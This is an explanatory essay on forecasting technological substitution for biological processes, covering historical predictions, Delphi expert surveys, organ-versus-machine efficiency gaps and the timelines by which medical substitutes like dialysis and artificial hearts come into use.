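# Forecasting when technology will replace biological processes

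## What is being forecast

Substitution occurs when a machine, a chemical process or an engineered product takes over a job that an organism, an organ or a biological product has done. Tractors replaced oxen and horses for ploughing, synthetic dyes replaced dye plants for colouring cloth, and engineered microbes replaced the glands of slaughtered pigs and cattle as a source of insulin. Whatever does the job now, such as an ox, a plant or a gland, is the incumbent. Whether a substitute can work is a question for biologists, chemists and engineers, but when it will take over also depends on prices, laws, tastes and the working life of the animals and equipment that people already own.

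Synthetic or mineral materials have already replaced many natural ones. Jason Crawford (2018), who writes on the history of technology, lists ivory, shellac, whale oil, guano and charcoal as examples, and adds rubber, silk, leather and dyes, which have been partly or completely replaced. Inventors often set out to find a substitute because they could see that the natural supply would not keep up with demand.

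Technology forecasting became an organised discipline after the Second World War. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defines it as the prediction of "the invention, timing, characteristics, dimensions, performance, or rate of diffusion" of a useful machine or process. Forecasting an invention is different from forecasting its diffusion, but some of the best-known predictions about replacing living things did not separate the two.

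### Three forecasts with dates

In September 1894, *McClure's Magazine* published an interview in which the French chemist Marcellin Berthelot predicted that chemistry would replace agriculture by the year 2000. Meat, flour and vegetables would all be artificial, according to the passages in Scientific American's *Foods in the Year 2000*. Wheat fields would vanish, and factories powered by the earth's internal heat would make food, probably as tablets. Berthelot was a serious chemist who had spent decades building organic compounds from simpler substances and had watched synthetic dyes and flavours replace farmed ones.

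Chemists later made parts of Berthelot's menu. Popular Science's *100 years ago, scientists thought we'd be eating food made from air* recounts that they were synthesising vitamins, thickeners, colours and flavours by the 1930s. Plants still grow most of what people eat, though. The closest thing to Berthelot's factory opened in Finland in 2024, where Solar Foods uses a living microbe to make protein powder from gases.

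In *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future* (1924), the Cambridge biochemist J. B. S. Haldane imagined a rather dull undergraduate of the 2070s writing an essay on the history of "ectogenesis", the growth of a child outside the body from egg to birth. In the essay, two scientists produce the first such child in 1951, France is producing 60,000 a year by 1968, and by the student's own day fewer than 30% of children in Britain are "born of woman". Because these dates come from a fictional student, it would be unfair to hold Haldane to them too strictly. In his own voice, he claimed only that the development was "neither impossible nor improbable".

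Technology has already replaced part of human reproduction. Doctors routinely fertilise human eggs in a dish and transfer the embryo to a uterus, and the first child conceived this way was born in 1978. But nobody has carried a human embryo from fertilisation to birth outside the body, and the Progress Educational Trust's *JBS Haldane and the Birth of IVF* (2023) described that prospect as still distant. The artificial wombs that researchers are testing in sheep are meant to keep premature babies alive through the last part of gestation.

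The most quoted of the three comes from Winston Churchill's *Fifty Years Hence* (1931): "We shall escape the absurdity of growing a whole chicken" for the sake of a breast or wing, by growing those parts separately in a suitable medium. The sentence gives no date, so the fifty years come from the title and from Churchill's general remarks about the coming half-century, though a version dated 1932, which heads Gizmodo's *Synthetic Hamburgers Are the Future*, does open with the words "Fifty years hence". Counting fifty years from 1931 puts the deadline in 1981. The Dutch-based researcher Mark Post presented a cultured hamburger, made of beef rather than chicken, in 2013, thirty-two years after that deadline, and Gizmodo put the price of a laboratory burger at $330,000. Companies have since sold small amounts of cultivated chicken, but practically all the chicken people eat still comes from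 whole birds raised by farmers.

### The dates that "when" can mean

All three men were forecasting a string of events. For any substitute the string runs roughly as follows.

1. *First demonstration.* Someone shows the substitute doing the defined job, at any cost. This is the date of technical feasibility.
2. *Functional parity.* The substitute does the job as well as the incumbent.
3. *Cost parity.* It does the job for the same cost.
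4. *First sale.* A customer outside the project pays for it.
5. *10% of the ceiling.* The ceiling is the share of the job at which substitution levels off, and it may lie far below 100%.
6. *50% of the ceiling.*
7. *90% of the ceiling.*

The order is only a guide. First sale often comes before cost parity, because some buyers will pay extra for novelty or for a property that the incumbent lacks. It can also come before the quality is settled. John Wesley Hyatt's company sold celluloid billiard balls as a replacement for ivory, but by Crawford's account a better plastic, Bakelite, later displaced the celluloid. Churchill, by contrast, wrote that the new foods would be practically indistinguishable from natural ones "from the outset", which puts functional parity at or before first sale.

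A forecaster can be right about one of these dates and decades wrong about another, mostly because the events have different causes. A few people in one laboratory can produce a first demonstration. Cost parity requires cheap inputs, cheap energy and a plant that runs at scale, and it also depends on the price of the incumbent product, which farmers and breeders keep pushing down. Wide use requires millions of buyers to change what they do, and sometimes requires a regulator's approval.

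The gap is widest for Berthelot's food. In a later interview, reprinted as *The Chemist as Creator*, he called the problem "solved in principle". He said chemists had been making fats and oils for forty years or more, and only economical manufacture remained. According to Distillations' *Brave New Butter* (2015), the chemist Carl Alsberg also thought in 1924 that carbohydrates, fats and amino acids were within reach of artificial production, but he calculated that making enough calories for the United States would consume much of the country's coal. Haldane knew of a process that turned cellulose into sugar with a 95% yield, but "at a prohibitive cost". The historian Warren Belasco calls such projects "theoretically possible but economically impractical", a phrase repeated in WGBH's *The Past Is Littered With Foods of the Future* (2015).

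Berthelot told *McClure's* that factories would make food "if it proved cheaper and better" than growing it. That is the right condition, but a forecaster who states it also has to estimate its probability. Suppose he had given synthetic food a 60% chance of becoming cheaper by 1970, and a 50% chance of displacing farming within thirty years once it was cheaper. His forecast for 2000 would then have been about 30%, plus a little for the chance that synthetic food became cheaper after 1970 but spread faster, which is much less confident than the picture in the magazine.

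Haldane did better here. The student's essay gives one date for the first child, another for production on a national scale, and a share of births a century after that. For food, Haldane allowed 120 years, "but not much more", before industry could produce a completely satisfactory synthetic diet on a commercial scale. That forecast is about production, and it is still open because its deadline is in the 2040s. Churchill, writing about method, made a related distinction. He thought one could predict inventions "with some assurance" but only guess at their effect on people's habits, which largely determine the last three dates on the list.

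The people who run such projects today tend to give separate dates for the first human studies and for general use. The Barcelona team behind fetaLife, an artificial-womb project, hopes to begin human studies in 2028 or 2029 and does not expect general clinical use before 2035, according to Onda Cero's *BCNatal aconsegueix mantenir un fetus prematur en una placenta artificial*.

Forecasts sometimes put replacement too late rather than too early. Haldane made fun of G. K. Chesterton for a novel in which horse-drawn hansom cabs were still on the streets a hundred years later; within six years, he said, there was one in a museum. Collections of failed future foods are good evidence of how forecasts go wrong but not of how often, because their compilers were looking for failures.

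### Writing a question that can be settled

The National Research Council's account of how to build a forecast begins with framing the problem, and much of the difficulty in forecasting substitution starts at this step. A usable question specifies the job, the place, the unit for measuring share, and the threshold. It also helps to specify in advance which statistics will settle the question.

A forecaster first needs to specify which job the technology will take over, because an organism usually does several. Shellac, the resin of the lac insect, once insulated electrical wires and was also used in gramophone records. Bakelite replaced it as insulation, and vinyl replaced it in records some decades later. The question "When will plastic replace shellac?" therefore had at least two correct answers, and "When will technology replace the cow?" has more.

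| Job of the cow | A unit of share | A question with an answer | A date already past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk protein | Tonnes of protein | When will protein from microbes be 10% of the milk protein that EU food makers buy? | First sale |
| Meat | Tonnes sold at retail | When will cultured beef be 10% of the beef sold in the United States? | First demonstration |
| Leather | Square metres of material | When will synthetics cover half of the new shoe uppers made in Italy? | First sale |
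| Traction | Hectares ploughed | When will tractors plough 90% of the cropland in Ethiopia? | 90% of the ceiling, in rich countries |

The dates differ by a century or more, and none of them is a forecast of the number of cattle. Hides are a by-product of beef, so a perfect synthetic leather would leave the herd about the same size as long as people kept buying beef.

The date of replacement depends on place, as the last row of the table shows. A replacement that happened long ago in Iowa may still be decades away in the Ethiopian highlands.

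A technology's measured market share can more than double depending on the unit. If cultured chicken makes up 10% of the chicken sold by weight and costs $3 per kilogram, while other chicken costs $1, buyers spend $30 on cultured chicken and $90 on the rest for every 100 kilograms sold. Cultured chicken then has 25% of the market by spending. A forecaster who predicts a 25% share without specifying the unit could claim success when the share by weight is only 10%.

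A substitute can also gain market share without displacing the natural product. If demand for a material grows tenfold and the natural supply stays the same, synthetics end up with 90% of the market even though growers and trappers sell as much as before. Something like this happened in many of Crawford's cases, where the natural source could not expand and the substitute met the new demand. Forecasting what will happen to the incumbent therefore requires a question about its output, in tonnes or animals.

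A forecast also needs a threshold for how far the replacement must go. Churchill's "we shall escape" could describe one restaurant or the whole poultry trade. Berthelot's prediction that fields would "disappear" sets a threshold, but one so extreme that no forecaster should choose it without a reason. His description of what the technology must do is also a problem. His son Daniel, who carried on the work in the 1920s, wanted sugar and starch "without the intervention of living organisms". The Finnish protein factory does not count under that wording because it uses living organisms, but it would count as a first sale if the question were about food that needs no farmland. It is best to settle both the threshold and the wording before such a factory exists.

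Which date to forecast depends on who will use the forecast. A research funder may care most about the first demonstration. A dairy farmer considering a loan for a new milking parlour needs to know when the technology will reach 10% and 50% of its ceiling in the markets where the milk is sold, and can almost entirely ignore the first demonstration.

### The shape of a takeover

Share is the fraction of the job, in the chosen unit, that the substitute does. When analysts plot it against time, the curve is often a stretched S that is nearly flat, then steep, then nearly flat again. At first few people use the substitute, so few others see it working, suppliers are small, and repairers are scarce. Each new user makes others more likely to switch, so growth speeds up. It slows once the easy customers have switched, because those who remain have some reason to hold out. In the logistic curve,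 the usual mathematical version, growth is proportional both to the share reached and to the share still to be gained. A substitute at 1% of its ceiling therefore gains share about 25 times more slowly than it will at the halfway point, and observers at that early stage tend to conclude that it isn't spreading.

Takeover time is the number of years the substitute needs to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. Adoption lag is the number of years between technical feasibility and a stated level of use.

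Suppose a substitute is first demonstrated in 2005, has a ceiling of 40% of the job, and has a takeover time of twenty years that begins in 2030. Its share is 4% in 2030, 20% in 2040 and 36% in 2050, so the adoption lag to half the ceiling is thirty-five years. In 2019, fourteen years after the demonstration, the same curve puts the share at about 0.4%, and a sceptic could fairly have called the substitute a laboratory curiosity. In 2050, an enthusiast who assumes that the ceiling is 100% would make the opposite mistake and expect most of the takeover still to come, when it is almost over.

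### The order of the work

The forecaster first writes a question that specifies the job, place, unit and threshold. The next step is to estimate when the substitute will do the job at all and when it will do it as well as the incumbent, using expert judgement and the record of technical progress. Cost parity needs a separate estimate based on the future prices of both the substitute and the incumbent. The forecaster then estimates the ceiling and the takeover time from early data on share or, if there are none, from comparable past cases, and allows for whatever may hold back a substitute that already works and is cheap. Finally, the forecaster combines these estimates into one forecast, giving a range of years with a probability attached and a separate probability that the substitute never reaches the threshold.

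## Asking experts for two dates

Forecasters have no prices or sales to project from when nobody has built a substitute, so they usually begin by asking people who know the technology. The standard method is the Delphi survey, in which experts answer the same questions in repeated rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Cuhls (2016), who has studied Japanese foresight, notes that Delphi was originally meant to assess science and technology, and especially to estimate when a technology would be realised.

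The best-known early example comes from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) approached about 150 people and got answers from 82, roughly half of them RAND staff or consultants. They divided the respondents into six panels, on subjects from scientific breakthroughs to weapons, and sent each panel four questionnaires about two months apart. The experts never met as a group, so no one could sway the rest by speaking well or being famous. People still quote the resulting dates, although each panel returned on average only fourteen to fifteen forms per round.

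### One item through four rounds

In the first round, Gordon and Helmer asked the panel on scientific breakthroughs to list inventions that seemed both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. They sorted the replies into 49 items, including chemical control over heredity.

In the second round, each expert spread the probability of each item over a series of time intervals. The researchers used those answers to work out the year by which each expert thought the item had a 50% chance of happening. The median year for control over heredity was 1993. A quarter of the experts' years fell before 1982 and another quarter after 2033.

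The third questionnaire told the panel that its members agreed the development would happen but disagreed about when. It also changed the item to control over hereditary *defects* through molecular engineering, a much smaller task. Experts now gave the years by which they thought there was a 50% and a 90% chance that it would have happened, and those whose answers were far from the majority's had to give reasons. The median moved to 2000, with quartiles of 1989 and 2015.

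For the last round, Gordon and Helmer changed the item to the feasibility, "not necessarily acceptance", of correcting *some* hereditary defects by modifying genes. They also relayed a minority's argument that this would take longer or never happen. The minority thought doctors would have to intervene in the embryo, so somebody would first have to develop gestation outside the body. The median stayed at 2000 and the quartiles narrowed to 1990 and 2010.

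The range of the middle half of the panel's answers had narrowed from 51 years to 26 and then 20. But the question had changed twice and so had some of the panelists, which means the narrowing may not show that the experts persuaded one another. Gordon and Helmer could only conjecture that the sharper wording had narrowed the range, and they were even less sure why the median had moved.

The date turned out to be about right. In 2000, doctors in Paris reported that they had treated infants with a severe inherited immune deficiency by adding a working gene to cells from their bone marrow. They did not need to reach the embryo, so the obstacle the minority had expected never arose. But the forecast was right largely because it included the word "some", as most inherited diseases still have no gene therapy.

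Two patterns in the RAND answers help in interpreting any survey of this kind. Experts put the 90% year about 1.8 times as far away as the 50% year, so if the 50% year was 2000, then 36 years away, the 90% year would typically be around 2029. They also disagreed more about the dates of more distant events. When the median answer was *x* years ahead, the quartiles were on average about ⅔*x* and 5/3*x* years ahead, or 1988 and 2024 for a median of 2000.

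### The other biological items

The RAND chart of scientific breakthroughs ranks 31 events by median date. Where the table below gives a range of years for an event, the range runs between the median dates of the events ranked on either side of it.

| Event | Median | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| New organs by transplant or prosthesis | 1971–75 | Surgeons were already transplanting kidneys in 1964; transplants became far more common in the 1980s |
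| Implanted artificial organs of plastic and electronics | 1975–83 | A patient received a permanent artificial heart in 1982 and lived 112 days |
| Commercially feasible synthetic protein for food | 1990–94 | Protein from a cultivated fungus went on sale in Britain in 1985 |
| Correction of some hereditary defects | 2000 | Success in a few patients in 2000 |
| Biochemicals that make new organs and limbs grow | 2000–20 | Nobody has regrown a human limb |

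If the panel was forecasting the first demonstration of an artificial heart, it got the date right. But Gordon and Helmer's sketch of the world of 1984, drawn from the same answers, describes implanting artificial organs as "common practice", and surgeons still prefer a donor's heart when they can get one. Whether the forecast for synthetic protein was right depends on whether protein made by a fungus counts, a problem Daniel Berthelot's wording also raised. In their own critique, Gordon and Helmer regretted asking for a specific date for events that were bound to happen gradually.

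The panel also forecast one substitution in the opposite direction, giving 2020 as the median date for breeding intelligent apes and cetaceans to do low-grade labour. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), RAND's own short retrospective, mentions this forecast and lists artificial organs among the successes and control of ageing among the failures. It does not score the whole list, so a success rate cannot be calculated from it.

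### A separate date for use

Japan has run a national Delphi survey about every five years since 1971. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a government institute, has been responsible for it since the fifth survey. In the ninth, about 2,900 experts answered questions on 832 topics in two rounds. NISTEP's *The 9th Science and Technology Foresight* (2010) defines two dates for each topic. The *technical* date is when what the topic describes will be achieved somewhere in the world. The *social* date is when it will be applicable or widely used in Japan, as a product or service that people can obtain.

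Asking for two dates clearly improves on RAND's single date, but the two dates refer to different places as well as different events. Part of the gap between them may therefore be the time a foreign invention takes to reach Japan. The social date also covers anything from first availability to wide use, so it may come well before the substitute reaches half of its ceiling.

In the ninth survey, experts forecast that a drug that prevents cancer from spreading would be developed in 2023 and reach general clinical use in 2032. For cheap, efficient thin-film solar cells, the dates were 2019 and 2027. The first cancer date has passed, but it is hard to say whether the forecast came true. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration approved apalutamide for one type of prostate cancer because it delayed metastasis. The answer depends on whether delaying the spread counts as preventing it, and whether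 one type of cancer is enough.

The newest survey, the twelfth, covers about 836 topics in eight fields and looks ahead to 2055, according to NISTEP's *Request to take part in the 12th Science and Technology Foresight* (2024). The science journalist Koiwai (2026) reports that the institute published the general report in March 2026. AMED, Japan's agency for medical research and development, lists paired dates for health topics that appear to come from this survey, and an earlier AMED list appears to come from the eleventh survey, of 2019. Several of the topics involve technologies that would replace something biological, such as a donor's cells or the animals companies use to test drugs.

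| Topic | Earlier list: technical, social | Later list: technical, social |
|---|---|---|
| Growing blood-forming stem cells in bulk, to end the donor shortage | 2027, 2030 | 2033, 2035 |
| Testing drugs on artificial organs or organoids (miniature tissues) grown from stem cells | 2028, 2030 | 2033, 2036 |
| Cell or gene therapy for failing nerve circuits, as in Parkinson's disease | 2029, 2032 | 2035, 2039 |
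| Regenerative products from other people's cells without rejection | 2031, 2034 | 2035, 2039 |

The later list also includes a method for growing modified human organs for transplant, with dates of 2035 and 2039. The gap between the two dates ranges from two to five years across the list's first thirteen topics, with a median of four. In the earlier list, the gaps range from two to four years.

The delay in both dates stands out more. In roughly five years, the technical dates in the table moved later by four to six years and the social dates by five to seven. In 2019, experts thought bulk stem cells were eight years away, and in 2024 a later group of experts thought they were nine years away.

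The short gaps are also somewhat doubtful. According to MEXT, the science ministry, respondents to the eleventh survey chose the technical date mostly from five-year bands. A published year such as 2033 must therefore have been interpolated within a band, and a three-year gap is narrower than those bands.

The gap between two medians can also differ a lot from the typical expert's gap. Suppose one expert gives a technical date of 2030 and a social date of 2032, a second gives 2033 and 2050, and a third gives 2040 and 2041. The median dates are 2033 and 2041, which are eight years apart, but the experts' own gaps are two, seventeen and one years, with a median of two. To estimate the lag, a forecaster should calculate it for each expert and then take the median.

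### How the forecasts turned out

For the ninth survey, twelve expert panels graded the 4,320 topics from the first five surveys as fully, partly or not realised. Yokoo's *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (2011) reports that about 70% were at least partly realised. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) again found about 70%, this time for 1,596 topics drawn from the sixth and seventh surveys and the remaining topics of the fifth.

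That figure depends heavily on the middle grade. The same institute's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the rates about twenty years after each survey.

| Survey | Year graded | Fully realised | Partly | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
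| Fourth (1987) | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The surveys' topics changed over time, so the results don't show that Japanese experts were getting worse. The first survey had many easy topics, with 24% being short-term forecasts, compared with under 2% in the fifth. Later surveys also had more topics about diffusion, meaning wide use, which graders found hard to call complete.

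"Partly realised" could be a generous grade. Yokoo lists thirteen topics from the fifth survey that came more than five years early, all only partly realised and nine of them in life science or health care. They include gene therapy for many genetic diseases, for which the grade seems fair, but also a balance in the earth's heat budget, which the panels graded as partly realised in 2009.

Topics failed most often because of technical difficulty, which accounted for over three quarters of failures in medicine and health care. Cost mattered more in energy, transport and construction. Some topics failed because a rival technology arrived or because few people wanted what was forecast. Respondents to the third survey expected 50% higher rice yields to be widespread by 1998, and the assessors attributed the failure to low need. Respondents to the fifth expected organ transplants in Japan to approach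 European and American levels by 2001, but the obstacle was social. A survey that asked only whether transplants were technically possible would have missed that obstacle.

The assessors did not compare predicted years with actual ones, because for many topics they could not pin down when the event had happened. The 70% therefore shows whether things happened by the time of grading, but gives almost no information about when. It doesn't show how large the typical error was, whether half the outcomes fell between the quartiles, or whether the gap between the technical and social dates was close to right. The lack of evidence about that gap is the most serious omission for a report on replacement.

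Some forecasts were too late and others too early. Just before the announcement of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, experts in the sixth survey forecast that livestock would be cloned from body cells by 2015. The first survey, a quarter of a century earlier, had given an earlier date, 2000, for a similar technique in laboratory animals. Yokoo attributes the miss to the use of a median, which hides the minority who see a breakthrough coming. Forecasts for preventing cancer metastasis were too early. In each of four surveys, experts expected a working method in roughly fifteen to twenty years: by 1993 in the 1977 survey, by 1999 or 2003 in the 1982 survey, by 2002 or 2005 in the 1987 survey, and by 2007 or 2011 in the 1992 survey.

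Life science was also the field where long forecasts were most often too late. Its experts had expected 46 topics to be realised after 2010, but the assessors found that 29 of them had been at least partly realised by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two topics were realised early. Yokoo suspects that the life science experts habitually assumed anything biological must take a long time.

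A fixed deadline makes timing easier to score. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely in the last third of the century. Richard Albright, in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), reported that a panel judged fewer than half to have arrived in time, although "very likely" ought to mean well above an even chance. The panel judged about 80% of the computing and communications forecasts correct, but less than half in every other field. Albright attributed the difference to steady trends in computing capability and cost, which were already visible in 1967. Kahn and Wiener did not use a Delphi survey, and the panel's verdict is also a matter of expert judgement.

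### Designing the questions

Gordon and Helmer thought their panels were too broad, because less informed answers had diluted those of the specialists. They proposed that respondents rate their own competence on each question. Forecasting a substitution is harder still because the two dates require different expertise. A cell biologist may know when bulk stem cells will work but have no idea how hospitals buy them. NISTEP asked the same people for both dates in its ninth survey, and nearly half of the respondents worked in universities. It would be better to ask the substitute's developers and their competitors when it will work, and to ask buyers, regulators and sellers of the incumbent when it will be used.

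A survey can fix the probability and ask for a year ("By what year is there a 50% chance?") or fix the year and ask for a probability ("What is the chance by 2040?"). With the first form, someone who gives a substitute a 40% chance of ever working has to answer "never", and the survey loses the 40% estimate, which the second form would keep. Surveys about AI have found that the two forms can also produce different dates from similar people. The safest course is to ask for probabilities at three or four fixed years, with "never" as a separate answer, and to give a random part of the sample the other form as a check.

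Questions about a technology's use are best made conditional on when it first works. RAND's weapons panel gave one set of dates assuming a crash programme and another assuming business as usual. When it then gave unconditional dates, its precision fell by 30% because each expert also had to guess which programme would happen. Similarly, an unconditional question about use requires respondents to guess when the technology will first work. A survey can avoid this by asking, "If this first works in 2035, what is the chance that it does 10% of the job by 2050?", and repeating the question for 2045.

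Suppose the builders say there is a 40% chance that the substitute first works in the 2030s and a 30% chance that it first works in the 2040s. Suppose the buyers put its chance of reaching 10% by 2050 at 50% if it first works in the 2030s and at 10% if it first works in the 2040s. The overall chance is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 23%. If the forecast proves wrong, the forecaster can at least see which group was mistaken.

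A published forecast may also change what it forecasts, particularly when a government uses the survey to plan research. Gordon and Helmer showed that this need not make forecasting circular. If publishing a probability *x* changes the true probability to *f*(*x*), the forecaster looks for a value where *f*(*x*) = *x*. For example, if *f*(*x*) = 0.3 + 0.4*x*, publishing 50% makes the true probability 50%.

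A Delphi panel's growing agreement between rounds is easy to over-read. When RAND repeated a question, the distance between the quartiles typically shrank to five eighths of what it had been. Some of that presumably came from better arguments and clearer wording, but Gordon and Helmer admitted that feedback also puts mild social pressure on the experts, and that they had not pressed dissenters hard enough for reasons. One of their automation items was a machine that could understand a standard IQ test and score above 150. After rewording, the interquartile range narrowed from 1985–2025 to 1984–2000, with a median of 1990. No machine could do it by 2000, so the experts who had replaced later dates with earlier ones had moved in the wrong direction. Anyone using a Delphi survey should therefore keep the first-round answers and treat the final range as a measure of how closely the panel agreed,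 rather than how wrong it might be.

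## Estimating when a substitute will work

A forecaster can check a panel's technical date against two calculations that need no survey. The first divides the gap in performance between a machine and the organ it would replace by the rate at which such machines improve. The second uses the record of earlier projects to estimate how long the remaining stages, such as animal tests and human trials, will take and how often projects fail.

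### Measuring the gap

Around 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano informally compared machines with organs that do similar work, looking at how much energy or mass each needs to reach a given level of performance. He estimated that a typical machine is 100 to 1,000 times less efficient than its biological counterpart, with a further gap of 100 to 10,000 times in manufacturing cost. Gaps this large are easier to handle in powers of ten, so a machine that is 1,000 times worse is three powers of ten behind.

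| Organ | Machine | Gap in use | Gap in cost of manufacture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney | Dialysis machine | 2–3 powers more energy | About 4 powers |
| Heart | Artificial heart | 1–2 powers more energy | Probably very large; no figure |
| Leaf | Solar panel | Panel slightly more efficient | About 6 powers |
| Eye | Camera sensor | 3–4 powers worse for the same energy | About 6 powers |
| Brain | Nvidia V100, an AI chip from 2017 | 1–2 powers more energy per operation | 4–5 powers |

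The kidney row shows how rough the arithmetic is. A dialysis machine draws 2 to 3 kilowatts, and a patient needs it for about ten hours a week, which averages out to around 170 watts. The human body runs on about 80 watts. Christiano did not know how much of that goes to the kidneys, so he assumed it matched their share of body weight, about 0.5%, and got roughly half a watt. By this estimate, the machine uses about 340 times as much power as the kidneys, or two and a half orders of magnitude more.

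His guess for the kidneys is too low. They use far more energy per gram than most tissue and account for roughly 8% of the body's resting energy use, or more than 6 watts. Using that figure shrinks the gap to a factor of about 27, or 1.4 powers of ten.

Christiano compared manufacturing costs in terms of energy. A $15,000 machine shared by fifteen patients costs $1,000 per patient, which would buy 20,000 kilowatt-hours at 5 cents each. The tissue of a kidney contains about 0.2 kilowatt-hours. The difference is five orders of magnitude, which he reduced to four because much of the machine's price covers things like licensing.

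Christiano had picked the machines by hand and found it hard to say what a representative sample would be. For many organs, a machine 100 times less efficient would be useless inside a patient, so hardly anyone tries to build one, and the worst gaps are missing from the table. He also suspected that energy might not make sense as a common unit, because the relative prices of the inputs differ so much. A solar panel captures slightly more of the sunlight than a leaf does, but it takes about 4,000 days to produce electricity worth its own price, while the fastest-growing water plants double in half a day. The panel is therefore slightly better than plants when measured by energy captured, but almost four orders of magnitude worse when its payback time is compared with their doubling time.

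### From a gap to a date

If a machine is *g* powers of ten behind and gains *r* powers a year, it draws level in *g*/*r* years.

Christiano compared the brain with a V100 chip, which did about 50 trillion operations a second on 300 watts. He put the brain at 1,000 trillion on 20 watts, making it 300 times more efficient than the chip, or 2.5 orders of magnitude. He then subtracted one order of magnitude, partly because the chip moves more data per operation and works at higher precision than the brain seems to need, and partly because 1,000 trillion was the top of his range for the brain. That left a gap of 1.5 orders of magnitude.

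To estimate the rate of improvement, he compared the V100 with a Celeron processor from 2000, which did 500 million operations a second on 20 watts. The raw difference is nearly four powers of ten, but he thought the real one was closer to three, and settled on about one power of ten every five years. At that rate, closing a gap of 1.5 powers of ten takes 7.5 years, so a chip should have matched the brain's energy efficiency in about 2025 or 2026.

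Nvidia rates the V100 at a peak of 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 300 watts, and the B200, a chip from 2024, at about 2,250 trillion on 1,000 watts. That is 5.4 times as many operations per watt, a gain of 0.73 powers of ten in seven years, while the assumed rate would have given 1.4. About half the gap was still open in 2024, and at the slower rate it would close in about 2031. The B200 does twice as many operations per watt at 8-bit precision, but Christiano had already allowed for lower precision when he reduced the gap, so using that figure would count the same gain twice.

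The forecast was wrong mainly about the rate of improvement, but the estimate of the gap between technology and biology is no more certain. Christiano thought the brain might do from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion operations a second. That range alone moves the date by five years at his rate and by nearly ten at the slower one. For the eye, the method gives no useful date, because he found little sign that camera sensors had improved between 2003 and 2008, and dividing the gap by a rate near zero gives an absurdly distant year.

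Energy parity is also the wrong event to forecast for most questions about replacing the brain's work, because a data centre's owner can supply a chip with as much power as the value of the work justifies. Aircraft don't match birds for energy efficiency either, but their engines deliver far more power than muscle can.

### Whether the gap predicts use

The energy gap between machine and organ does not explain why dialysis came into wide use before artificial hearts. Christiano estimates that a dialysis machine uses up to 1,000 times as much energy as a kidney, while an artificial heart uses only 10 to 100 times as much as a natural one. Dialysis became practical in the 1960s and now keeps more than three million people alive, but artificial hearts remain rare. Picard Medical (2026), which owns the maker of the SynCardia heart, counts just over 2,100 implants in 27 countries and calls its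 device the most widely used. Surgeons have implanted the French Carmat heart in 122 patients, according to Euronews' *French heart surgeon Alain Carpentier, creator of Carmat artificial heart, dies* (2026). With the corrected figure for the kidney, the two gaps are about equal, which still would not predict such a large difference in use.

In 1972 John Norman, who led a Harvard team working on a nuclear-powered heart, claimed that an electrically powered artificial heart was already more energy-efficient than the natural organ, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Medical School Team Successfully Implants Nuclear Powered*. Christiano's figures contradict this claim, but even if Norman was right, this efficiency did very little for patients.

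Whether a machine can do the organ's job from outside the body matters much more. Waste builds up in the blood over days, so a patient can manage without working kidneys between dialysis sessions, and the machine can be heavy and inefficient. Willem Kolff built a working dialysis machine in the Netherlands in 1943. For years doctors could use dialysis only for short-term kidney failure, because each session damaged blood vessels that they needed for the next. In 1960 Belding Scribner's group in Seattle solved this problem with a Teflon tube that stayed in the patient's arm. The 17-year delay between a machine that worked and one that could keep a patient alive indefinitely had nothing to do with energy. Dialysis replaces only the kidney's filtering of the blood, and doctors supply the missing hormones as drugs. The liver's functions are much harder to separate in this way, and Christiano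 thought that many of them were too poorly understood to copy.

A heart, by contrast, can't stop for two days while a technician repairs it. It beats about 100,000 times a day, so a beating replacement has to complete more than 35 million cycles in its first year without breaking, causing clots or letting infection in along its power line. The longest anyone has lived on a total artificial heart is 1,374 days, according to the review *Tissue Engineering and Regenerative Medicine*. In one group of patients it describes, 10% of the devices failed, 24% of patients died while on the device, and 53% had infections that spread through the body.

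A newer artificial heart, the BiVACOR, is designed to avoid wear by using a single spinning pump that magnets hold in place without contact. Méchin (2026), in *Un patient survit plus de 100 jours avec un cœur artificiel*, reports that its sixth recipient lived on it for more than 100 days before he received a donor heart, while earlier recipients had spent at most 27 days on it. A few months of support can't show that the pump will last ten years. The article calls the result a world first, which can only be true of this device, because Barney Clark lived for 112 days on a different artificial heart after his operation in 1982.

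Whether a substitute is used also depends on what else a doctor can offer. In 1960 the alternative to long-term dialysis was nearly always death, so patients accepted a machine far worse than a kidney. Someone with a failing heart may get a donor's heart or a ventricular assist device, a pump that helps the natural heart without replacing it. The review *Heart Failure and Mechanical Circulatory Assist Devices* limits the total artificial heart to patients who are waiting for a transplant and whom no other device can help.

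The efficiency gap is still worth measuring when efficiency is the obstacle, as it is for an implant that must run on a small battery without heating the surrounding tissue. For most substitutes, it is better to ask what prevents the prototype from being used in patients.

### Counting the stages that remain

A medical substitute usually has to be tested in animals, used in a human for the first time, tested in a randomised trial (which assigns treatments by chance) and approved by a regulator. The probability that a project wins approval within *t* years is *p* × *G*(*t*), where *p* is the probability that it ever wins approval and *G*(*t*) is the fraction of successful projects that win approval within *t* years.

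In *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (2024), Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues measured how often and how quickly treatments advance from animal studies to human studies and approval. They traced 367 treatments for 54 diseases from the first published animal study. Among the 281 treatments whose first animal study was more than ten years old, 50% had reached any human study, 40% a randomised trial and 5% approval. Treatments that reached these stages took a median of 5, 7 and 10 years respectively.

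A project chosen at its first animal study has roughly a 2.5% chance of approval within ten years, because only 5% of such projects succeed and about half of those take longer. It would be badly wrong to say that approval takes ten years for such a project, since that figure describes only the projects that succeed. If failures are included, the median project is never approved. The ten-year figure is also uncertain. It rests on only 14 approvals, the slowest of which took 34 years, and Ineichen and colleagues could not calculate an upper limit for it.

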